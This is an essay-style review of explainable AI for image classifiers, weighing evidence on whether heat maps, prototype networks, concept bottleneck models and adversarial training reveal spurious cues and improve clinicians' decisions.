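Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues raised this problem for medicine in 2021. The region that a heat map highlights on an X-ray contains some things that matter to a doctor and others that don't, and the map doesn't show which affected the network. Doctors guess, probably choosing the sign they would have looked for, and are reassured. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore advised hospitals to rely on thorough testing rather than on explanations of single decisions.

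Interviews with doctors suggest that an explanation can persuade and still mislead. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a radiologist said that a heat map increased confidence "because I can see what it saw." But the heat map showed only which areas of the image influenced the system's answer, not what the system detected in them. Another radiologist in the study wanted the system to explain how it had reached its answer, which a heat map can't do.

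The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that heat maps often highlight surgical staples, pen marks and traces of the scanner. It treats this as a weakness of the maps, but if a network relies on staples, a map that highlights them is correct and useful. The review's more serious warning is that a map that agrees with a doctor's intuition can increase unwarranted trust in the network.

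Cynthia Rudin gave an example in 2019 in which a heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" in a photograph of a husky looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The husky map seems convincing by itself because it covers the dog's face. Both maps may be accurate, since the same region can affect the scores of both classes. But if the map for an absurd answer looks just as good, the map for the right answer is no reason to believe that the network recognised a dog. Anyone can check this by requesting the map for another class, but people may not think to do so when the software shows only the winning class.

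Rudin also argued that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the network on every image could replace the network. If an explanation matches on 90% of images, it gives a false account of one decision in ten, and the reader can't tell which decisions those are.

This is a strong argument against a simple model that stands in for the whole network, but a weaker one against explanations that claim less. An occlusion score correctly gives the effect of covering one patch, and it becomes false only when someone takes it for a full account of the network's decision. Even a simple model that matched all of the network's answers would not necessarily explain them, because it could reach the same answers for different reasons. Zerilli gives the example of software that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending from their age and criminal record. If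 these are correlated with race, an explanation that cites race might predict the scores well, even though race was never an input.

Misleading explanations matter more in law, because people may have to act on the reasons they receive. A Canadian bill of 2022, for example, would have required organisations to give the "reasons or principal factors" behind an automated prediction. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that the usual methods can't meet such a demand. The explanations these methods give, which Babic and Cohen call "fool's gold," are not unique or sincere, and they are produced only after the decision.

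The weakest of these complaints is about timing, since a pathologist also establishes a cause of death after the fact. "Sincere" is an odd word for software, which has no motives to hide, but Babic and Cohen are right that these methods don't guarantee that the factors an explanation names are the ones behind the decision. The most serious complaint is that the explanations are not unique. If correct methods can give a cat's ears a score of 0 or 0.5, a company can choose the explanation that suits it, and someone who wants to appeal may argue against a reason that played no part in the decision.

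Zachary Lipton warned in 2016 that developers who keep the explanations people like and drop the rest may unintentionally produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) supports this concern with evidence from language models. People rated several kinds of explanation by how well each helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the text the model had written while working on the problem lowest, and explanations generated separately afterwards highest. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at noticing wrong answers.

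When people found an explanation unhelpful, they trusted the answer less. They were usually right to do so, because most of those answers were wrong. These figures come from a model's written reasoning, so they don't carry over to heat maps of images. But a developer who chooses between heat map methods by asking users which they prefer would also reward explanations that seem helpful.

### Can an explanation reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

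The students in the husky experiment saw photographs in which the cue was plainly visible. An engineer who receives a trained network may not know what to look for, or may have no images that contain the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

They trained CNNs on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class in each collection to an artificial cue. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of the answers changed to the linked class, the network counted as unsound. If fewer than 10% changed for every cue and class, it counted as sound.

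The researchers then compared heat maps from both kinds of network. They used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays with the hospital tag. Its middle columns show how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag.

| Method | Unsound network, tag visible | Sound network, tag visible | Similarity of the two networks' maps when there is no tag |
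|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

When the tag was visible, the maps marked it for the network that relied on it, but they also marked it to a considerable extent for the network that did not use it. Someone who saw a bright tag on a single map could easily conclude that a sound network relied on the tag. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

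The last column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not help detect the problem when the tag is absent, although three of the four values indicate only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But two sound networks may also produce different maps, and an engineer has only one network, so a difference helps only if the engineer can recognise it as a sign of trouble.

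To find out whether people could, the researchers asked 200 volunteers to rate whether they would recommend networks that identified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the volunteers had trained a machine learning model, and some received a warning about possible spurious cues. The study tested heat maps, scores for how much named concepts affected a network's answer, and lists of the training images that had influenced the answer most. The table gives the median ratings.

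| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Unsound network, no warning | Unsound network, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the unsound network. Even without a warning, the explanations helped a little. They lowered its rating from 4 to 3, and with heat maps the sound network kept its 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical volunteer was undecided about a network they should have rejected.

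A missing cue can also cause an error. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red patch as a shortcut to the answer "sheep". The network often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not show the patch in these photographs because they didn't contain it. In the earlier test with a marker in a fixed position, Grad-CAM highlighted the empty spot, but a viewer would have needed to know that the marker was normally there. The researchers found the patch by identifying the training photographs that had most influenced the wrong answer and mapping the pixels responsible.

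Examining many maps together also reduces the dependence on luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a few sensible maps can't rule out that a network relies on a suspicious cue, because the cue may appear only in other images. A method called SpRAy therefore sorts a large collection of heat maps into groups of similar maps, so a person can inspect a handful of groups instead of thousands of maps. For example, if a tenth of the maps for one class are bright in the same corner, they may form their own group. The person must still recognise what the maps in a group have in common.

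Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied directly to Adebayo and colleagues by showing that the similarity measures were hard to interpret, since heat maps of pure noise scored almost the same as ideal ones in a simple test. In place of a human judge, they trained a second classifier to decide whether an explanation came from a sound or an unsound network. For each artificial cue, they trained 100 networks of each kind on simple computer-generated shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test.

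With heat maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for faint noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on images without the cue, as long as they belonged to the class linked to it. The maps therefore contained traces of the problem that people often could not see.

This shows that the fault lies partly with the human viewer, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The classifier had learned from thousands of maps labelled as sound or unsound, all for the same cue it later had to detect, and an engineer would already have to know that cue to assemble such a collection.

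### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

A doctor doesn't need to find the network's faults if the explanation leads to better diagnoses of patients. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table counts the studies that measured each outcome directly.

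| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanations | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians trusted the AI more | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnoses or other decisions improved | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians were better protected from the AI's mistakes | 6 | 2 |

The contrast between trust and safety is what the critics would expect. In one study, researchers deliberately chose cases that the AI got wrong, and clinicians followed it in 86% of them. The two positive safety results came from systems designed to make doctors hesitate, one of which presented arguments for opposing diagnoses. Still, six studies are few, and the evidence across the field is weak. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight at low risk of bias.

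The 23 positive results for decisions also look better than they are. One comes from a study of 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with an AI's answer and a heat map. With the answer alone, their accuracy was 87.7%, and the heat map's additional gain was not statistically significant. In an emergency department, 45 doctors received an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients, and their diagnoses did not change.

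Heat maps can make decisions worse. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and students to look for injuries in X-rays of arms and hands. The participants judged each X-ray first without AI feedback, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

| Examinations | X-ray alone | After the heat map | After the AI's diagnosis |
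|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Most of the benefit came from the diagnosis and hardly any from the heat map. When an injury was present, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after people saw the heat map, then rose to 72.4% when they received the diagnosis. Students changed their minds after seeing a heat map more often than qualified radiographers did.

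The conditions were unfavourable. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and many participants used their phones. They also saw the map before the AI's answer, so they couldn't tell whether a bright area meant the network had found a fracture there. A better network with a different display might well do less harm. But hospitals also use networks that did well in the laboratory and do worse on their own patients, as this one did.

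Two studies suggest that explanations can help. In one of them, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists examined 912 scans without heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read the scans about 25% faster. But the heat maps always came at the second reading, so the radiologists may have improved because they had already seen the scans.

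The other, far larger study, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), had 4,302 lay people classify written reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. This may be because reports consist of words, so a reader can check whether a phrase in an explanation supports the answer. LIME also did well with text in 2016, when it helped lay people choose the better of two classifiers. The worse one had scored 94.0% on the original test but only 57.3% on new web pages, while the better one had scored 88.6% and 69.0%.

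Inaccurate heat maps may explain the disappointing results with images. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy matters by inventing both the data and the AI, so that they knew the correct explanation. They used graphs of values over time because people have no intuitions about them. Each of 200 participants saw highlighted stretches that overlapped with the true ones by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's answers in 20 more rounds without feedback.

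People predicted less well when explanations were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. Making a heat map more faithful therefore does not guarantee that people will understand the network better.

People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, which a user of a real system can't check.

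### Are people's own reasons any better?

Zerilli thinks the critics ask too much. A council that bans tall buildings might say it wanted to protect nearby parks. Nobody demands scans of the councillors' brains, although the stated reason leaves out nearly everything that happened in them. If a machine takes over a decision from a person, the same kind of reason should normally be enough.

Zerilli builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. A chess player can predict a computer's next move without studying its code, by treating the program as if it wanted to win and knew the rules. Similarly, people can summarise the husky classifier as if it believed that snow indicates a wolf. In Zerilli's view, such a summary is acceptable if it is short enough to understand and good enough to predict what the system will do, even if it doesn't describe the system's inner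 workings. "Snow indicates a wolf" meets both conditions and is enough for anyone to reject the classifier's reasoning.

This is a good answer to Rudin's claim that every explanation must be wrong somewhere, since people manage well with incomplete reasons. But prediction is a demanding condition, and there is little evidence that explanations of networks meet it. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, four common methods predicted how image classifiers respond to small changes about as well as guessing did. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that two variables predict reoffending about as accurately as a tool that uses 137. Zerilli cites their research as showing that two variables are enough to predict the tool's scores, but two yes-or-no tools that are each right 65% of the time could still disagree on up to 70% of cases.

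Predicting an AI's answers correctly also doesn't prove that an explanation of them is right. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' study predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Similarly, the explanations "snow" and "a light background" predict the same answers until someone tests a photo of a husky on sand.

Zerilli argues that a network's reasons are no less reliable than a person's because a network has no hidden motives. But a heat map comes from a separate method, and the developer who chose it may well have motives. A councillor can also answer follow-up questions, and colleagues who were in the room can contradict the answer.

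The philosopher Will Fleisher defends post-hoc explanations by comparing them to the idealisations that scientists use. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. It still explains why halving a gas's volume at a constant temperature doubles its pressure, because the details it leaves out hardly affect the result. A linear model that LIME fits around one image is false in a similar way, and it too could give people real understanding of what mattered to the decision.

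A good heat map would need known limits, like those of the gas law. Engineers can rely on that law because they know where it fails, such as at very high pressures. Someone who looks at a heat map seldom knows how far the image can change before the map stops applying, or whether the details it leaves out matter. Researchers can find out by testing, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they included photographs of a wolf without snow and a husky with it. The classifier's mistakes on those photographs were better evidence that it relied on snow than the explanation was.

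Even a well-tested idealisation does not settle the skin-cancer case. Zerilli concedes that when nobody can account for a correlation, a rich explanation of the system may not be enough to judge its decision. Still, it would be rash to dismiss the finding for that reason alone.

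## Can a network be built so that its reasons make sense?

Rudin distrusts explanations that come from outside a network and wants people to build models that don't need them. For an image classifier, this usually means adding a step that a person can read, such as a sum of votes, a comparison with examples or a list of named features. The network has to use this step to reach its answer, so the explanation is part of the calculation.

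### Votes from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, altered ResNet-50 so that it processes each small patch of a photograph separately. They replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters, which combine neighbouring cells, with 1 × 1 filters, which do not. The resulting network, BagNet, turns each patch p into a list of 2,048 numbers, h(p). Apart from a constant, the score for class k is

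Sₖ = (1/N) Σₚ wₖ · h(p),

where N is the number of patches and wₖ contains a weight for each of the 2,048 numbers. Each term in the sum is one patch's vote for the class, and the score is the average vote.

The table shows how often the right ImageNet class was among the network's top five predictions. The figures for the smallest patches and the ordinary ResNet-50 come from Geirhos and colleagues.

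| Patch size in pixels | Right class in the top five |
|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 70.0% |
| 17 × 17 | 80.5% |
| 33 × 33 | 87.6% |
| Whole image (ordinary ResNet-50) | 92.9% |

With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, BagNet already matches AlexNet. Even a 33 × 33 patch covers only about 2% of the photograph.

Because BagNet adds up the votes, a patch counts for the same amount whatever else is in the picture. An image of only five wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle. Addition also avoids the problem of the cat's ears, which different heat map methods can score as 0 or 0.5. BagNet computes each patch's share of the score directly, so no separate method has to estimate it.

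Brendel and Bethge found that many of the patches with the strongest votes were odd. The best evidence for a tench, a large fish, was often a patch showing fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. Text was the main evidence for book jackets, so the network confused them with printed T-shirts and websites. It labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces in it looked like those of a green apple.

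BagNet shows that the two sources of opacity can occur separately, because its simple rule exposes strange cues without explaining them. Anyone can follow the averaging, but it doesn't reveal that fingers are evidence for a fish because people hold up their catch for photographs. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, this cue is unintuitive, since it makes sense once someone explains it. The averaging would be just as easy to follow if nobody could explain the winning patches.

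BagNet also simplifies only the last part of the calculation. A 33 × 33 patch contains 3,267 colour values, which still pass through dozens of layers before they become a vote. People can see which patch influenced the decision but have to guess which of its features mattered.

Even the simple part, comparing the evidence for each species, is hard to do by eye. *HIVE* (2021) reports experiments in which 950 people used four kinds of explanation. For BagNet, participants saw heat maps for four possible bird species and had to say which one the network had chosen, which was the one with the most evidence. They were right 50.4% of the time when the network had identified the bird correctly and 30.0% when it had not, compared with 25% for guessing. Printing the total evidence for each species beside its map would solve this problem.

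ResNet-50, an ordinary network, seems to rely on much of the same local evidence as BagNet, although it combines that evidence in a more complicated way. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares of each image that BagNet had ranked highest and ran the result through ResNet-50. The average probability of ResNet-50's leading class fell to between 0.26 and 0.29. When they instead masked the squares chosen by four heat map methods applied to ResNet-50 itself, the average probability was between 0.38 and 0.55.

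### "This looks like that"

People cannot tell from a vote what a patch has in common with other pictures of the same class. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) tried to show this with ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored examples called prototypes. They trained it to recognise 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each.

Ordinary convolutional layers first turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell z is a list of numbers. A prototype p is a list of the same length. If d² is the squared distance between the two lists, their similarity is

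s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With an ε of 0.0001, identical lists score 9.2. The similarity falls to 4.6 when d² is 0.01 and to 0.7 when d² is 1. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 cells.

The score for class k is then a weighted sum, Σⱼ wₖⱼsⱼ. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a species and its own prototypes and −0.5 between it and all other prototypes. Training later pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the score comes mainly from good matches. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype head with a similarity of 6.499, and the wing a prototype wing with 4.392. With weights of 1, these matches would add 10.891 to the woodpecker's score.

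To make the prototypes visible, the training procedure replaces each one with the closest cell from a training photograph of the same species. The software can then show the user a real picture of a head and present it as similar to the new bird's head.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) tested how well people understood such explanations. In one experiment, participants saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class the network had chosen. In another, they judged whether the matched regions showed similar things. The table compares ProtoPNet with two later designs.

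| Network | People predicted its answer | People found its matches similar |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% | 40.4% |
| TesNet | 92.9% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% | 31.7% |

People could nearly always work out ProtoPNet's answer from comparisons that mostly made no sense to them. The figures in the first column are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used only photographs for which the top ten prototypes gave the same answer as the full set, and they labelled each prototype with a class number and a confidence level. Participants could therefore find the answer by comparing the numbers, without looking at the birds. This still supports the conclusion that people can work out the answer without understanding the comparisons. ProtoPool did badly because its classes share prototypes and most of its decisions depend on far more than ten prototypes.

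The matches have a problem similar to the imaginary cat filter's. Researchers have an exact formula for the similarity but can't say what kind of resemblance it measures. Training only requires a photograph to be closer to the prototypes of its own class than to those of other classes. In one test by Davoodi and colleagues, TesNet classified seven kinds of animal with about 88% accuracy using a single prototype for each, although the matched regions didn't look much alike.

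Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the resemblance can fail in both directions. They first changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, although the network still named the right species.

They also trained ProtoPNets after saving the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when pictures come from different sources. The networks found strong matches in compressed test photographs of these species. The matches were much weaker in the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to people. The networks had relied on traces of compression, but their explanations showed heads and wings. A built-in explanation can therefore hide a shortcut, just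 as a separate heat map can.

Newer designs have not closed the gap between the two kinds of similarity. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on these networks and described the gap as unresolved. A match still doesn't reveal whether colour, shape or texture produced it, and training the same design again can produce different prototypes. But the pictures sometimes expose a shortcut. In a network that sorts skin lesions, one prototype for "benign" showed a coloured patch that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions.

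### Naming the features first

Concept bottleneck models use words where ProtoPNet uses pictures. One network, g, estimates how likely it is that each named concept is present in the image, such as black wings or a short bill. A second network, f, predicts the label from these estimates:

c = g(x), y = f(c).

People have to label the concepts in the training images as well as the classes. Developers can train the two networks separately or jointly, using a loss that combines the errors in the concepts and the final label. If f is a short weighted sum, people can follow the last step, and because the concepts are familiar, they can often judge whether it makes sense.

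The design also lets people correct the network. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. The model then recalculates its answer using that information.

All this depends on the scores meaning what their names suggest. Suppose crows and ravens both count as having black wings, but g gives crows a score of 0.90 and ravens 0.95. The label "black wings" can't tell the two birds apart, yet f can separate them by checking whether the score is above 0.925. A user who reads "black wings: yes" has no idea that the number also identifies the species. Researchers call this leakage. In the notation of information theory, a concept leaks information about the label when

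I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another, Ĉ is the predicted score, C is the concept's true value and Y is the label.

Without leakage, a model could not be more accurate than the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that some models are, and treats the surplus as a measure of leakage. Correcting a concept by hand may then make the model less accurate. For example, replacing the raven's 0.95 with a 1 makes the concept's value correct but erases the information that f was using.

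Rounding each score to 0 or 1 blocks this route. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls such rounding an ad hoc remedy and warns that designs with richer descriptions of each concept may leak more. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found this pattern in one training run of each of four designs. A standard concept bottleneck had a leakage score of 0.052 and a richer one 0.098. A third design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that the listed concepts led to the answer.

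*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the models. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that still classifies well must be getting its information some other way, which is called leakage. The paper's new design, which accounts for how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. A "label-free" model, which does without human concept labels, leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

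Even a score that leaks nothing about the class may measure the wrong concept. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, and their network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. Two of these predictions persisted when the researchers removed the whole head. Certain bills go with certain bodies, so a network can infer the bill from the body.

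One controlled experiment used generated images that each contained two to four shapes from a set of six. In one training set, a torus (ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together or not at all. On test images where the two shapes varied independently, the network was right about the torus 99.5% of the time but about the icosphere only 43.1%. It had apparently learned to recognise the torus and reported an icosphere whenever it found a torus. This would also explain why it did worse than guessing on the icosphere, since each image has room for only a few shapes and the presence of a torus therefore makes an icosphere slightly less likely.

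With the full training set, the problem appeared only when the correlation was about 0.9 or higher, but with less training data it appeared at lower correlations too. Such strong correlations are uncommon in the collection of bird photographs, where only 119 of 5,095 pairs of concepts had a correlation above 0.6. Training a separate network for each concept, and giving extra weight to images that contain only one concept from a correlated pair, gave promising first results.

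Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model that has no concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless that information gets through another way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage but training the model to give the right label when people have corrected all its concepts, so that corrections remain useful.

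This is a good case for leakage when the aim is accuracy or the ability to correct mistakes, but a weaker one when the aim is explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list can't fully explain a prediction even if nothing leaks. But if f receives only true-or-false concepts, the list contains everything f used, even if the prediction is poor. With leakage, the user can't tell how much of the reason is missing from the list.

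Concept bottlenecks can reduce both complexity and counterintuitive correlations in the step from concepts to label, but an ordinary CNN still maps pixels to concepts. A named concept may also predict the label for no known reason, as in the imaginary case of skin cancer and pneumonia.

### Training that gives clearer gradients

Readable steps don't protect a network against small perturbations. Noise moved a prototype from a head to a stomach. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) found in a small test on 15 bird species that slight changes to concept scores could flip the answer. Adversarial training addresses this weakness without changing the network's design. It also makes gradient maps look more meaningful to people.

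A linear classifier shows why. Suppose its score is Σ wᵢxᵢ, and input i leans towards the correct label by μᵢ on average. Giving the input a weight of size |wᵢ| raises the average score for the correct label by |wᵢ|μᵢ, but an attacker who can change each input by ε can use input i to lower that score by |wᵢ|ε. The weight therefore improves the average score under attack only if μᵢ is larger than ε. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, μᵢ is smaller than ε for the weak inputs, so adversarial training drives their weights towards zero.

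The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. After ordinary training, its gradient map includes thousands of faint weights, which look like noise, while after adversarial training only the strong ones remain. Much the same reasoning applies to a CNN, because it behaves almost like a linear model very close to a given image. Changing each pixel by a small amount ε can raise the CNN's loss by roughly ε Σ|∂L/∂xᵢ|, and adversarial training keeps this sum low. Large gradients remain mainly where they help to detect something that a tiny change can't imitate, such as the edge of an object. Tsipras and colleagues found that gradient maps of robust networks followed the outlines of objects, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise.

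Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbing an image along a robust network's gradients can also change what people see in it, so the improvement is more than cosmetic.

Adversarial training doesn't shorten the calculation, though, or remove spurious cues that are easy to see. A metal token in the corner of an X-ray, for example, is large and bright, and a tiny perturbation can't make it look like another hospital's token. Carter and colleagues' experiment with scattered pixels showed that adversarial training also leaves some cues that people find meaningless. A clear gradient map may even be more misleading than a noisy one, because a viewer who recognises the outline of a lung may assume that the network uses it as a doctor would.

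### Does accuracy have to suffer?

Rudin argues that people need not give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, cites ProtoPNet as an example for images and describes its accuracy as comparable to that of black-box models. Chen and colleagues had compared it with ordinary networks on cropped photographs of birds:

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary version |
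|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network with both versions of VGG, and up to 3.5 points less accurate with the other networks. Across all the networks, the average loss was less than one point, although the best ordinary network was 2.1 points ahead of the best ProtoPNet. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best specialised networks of the time. But three networks with ten prototypes per species have 6,000 prototypes in total, which makes the scoring sheet much longer. Combining three ordinary networks might also have raised their accuracy.

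These results support Rudin's claim for one task, but they don't show that a network's reasons can be made sensible without losing accuracy. ProtoPNet simplified the last step but kept a measure of similarity that people mostly didn't recognise, so it could still use strange patterns such as traces of compression. According to Elhadri and colleagues, accuracy can fall when developers use people's feedback to change the prototypes, if the useful features don't match human intuition.

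Other measured losses are larger. BagNet with 33 × 33 patches has a top-five accuracy 5.3 points below that of the ordinary ResNet-50, so it leaves the right class out of its top five about 75% more often. In a 2026 study by Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training lowered medical networks' accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points. Elhadri and colleagues list uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons people seldom use prototype networks, and Espinosa Zarlenga reports that label-free concept models still tend to be less accurate than opaque ones. A small loss is achievable on some image tasks, but nobody has shown that it is typical.

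Some of the accuracy lost by making a network legible may not be worth keeping. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network owed part of its high score to recognising hospitals, and a model that could not use this cue would have scored lower on the same test. To find out how much useful accuracy is lost, researchers would have to compare the models on images from new places.

Participants in *HIVE* were willing to give up some accuracy for explanations. They would choose a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. Yet when they saw ProtoPNet's explanations for wrong answers, they believed 53.6% of those answers were right.

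### The marker that looks harmless

A thought experiment separates the value of accuracy from the appeal of a familiar reason. Suppose software looks for cancer in microscope images of tissue and can use either of two protein clusters. Cluster A has an AUC of 0.99 but looks harmless, even to an expert. Cluster B has an AUC of 0.989 and is large, dark and ugly, as people imagine cancer to be. The two occur together in all but one in a million of the cancerous cells that the software correctly identifies. The software gives A slightly more weight, and a doctor who sees this asks the developers to favour B.

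If each cluster is either present or absent, its AUC is the average of the proportion of cancerous cells it flags and the proportion of healthy cells it does not flag. Both clusters flag almost the same cancerous cells, so nearly all of B's deficit of 0.001 must come from flagging more healthy cells. Relying on B would therefore mean about two extra false alarms for every 1,000 healthy cells.

One can argue that the developers should refuse, because patients would get less accurate diagnoses so that the model could match the doctor's sense of what cancer looks like. The argument extends to explainable models in general. Making a model legible takes time and computing power that could have made it more accurate, and nobody knows how much accuracy is lost. Anyone who would refuse a known loss of 0.001 should therefore hesitate to accept a loss of unknown size.

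The example is a good reason not to insist on familiar cues, but it is no reason to avoid legible models. Software that reports how much weight it gives to two visible clusters is not inscrutable. At worst, cluster A is nonintuitive, because doctors can't say why it correlates with cancer. The doctor and the developers can discuss the choice only because they can see which clusters the software uses.

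The example also assumes that A's small advantage is real and will last. Pathologists have independent evidence for B if other research, and not just its frightening appearance, links clusters like it to cancer. They have no such evidence for A, whose advantage might depend on how one laboratory stains its slides. The developers could test both clusters on tissue from other laboratories, especially on cells that contain only one of them. If A still causes fewer false alarms there, its harmless appearance is no reason to give it less weight.
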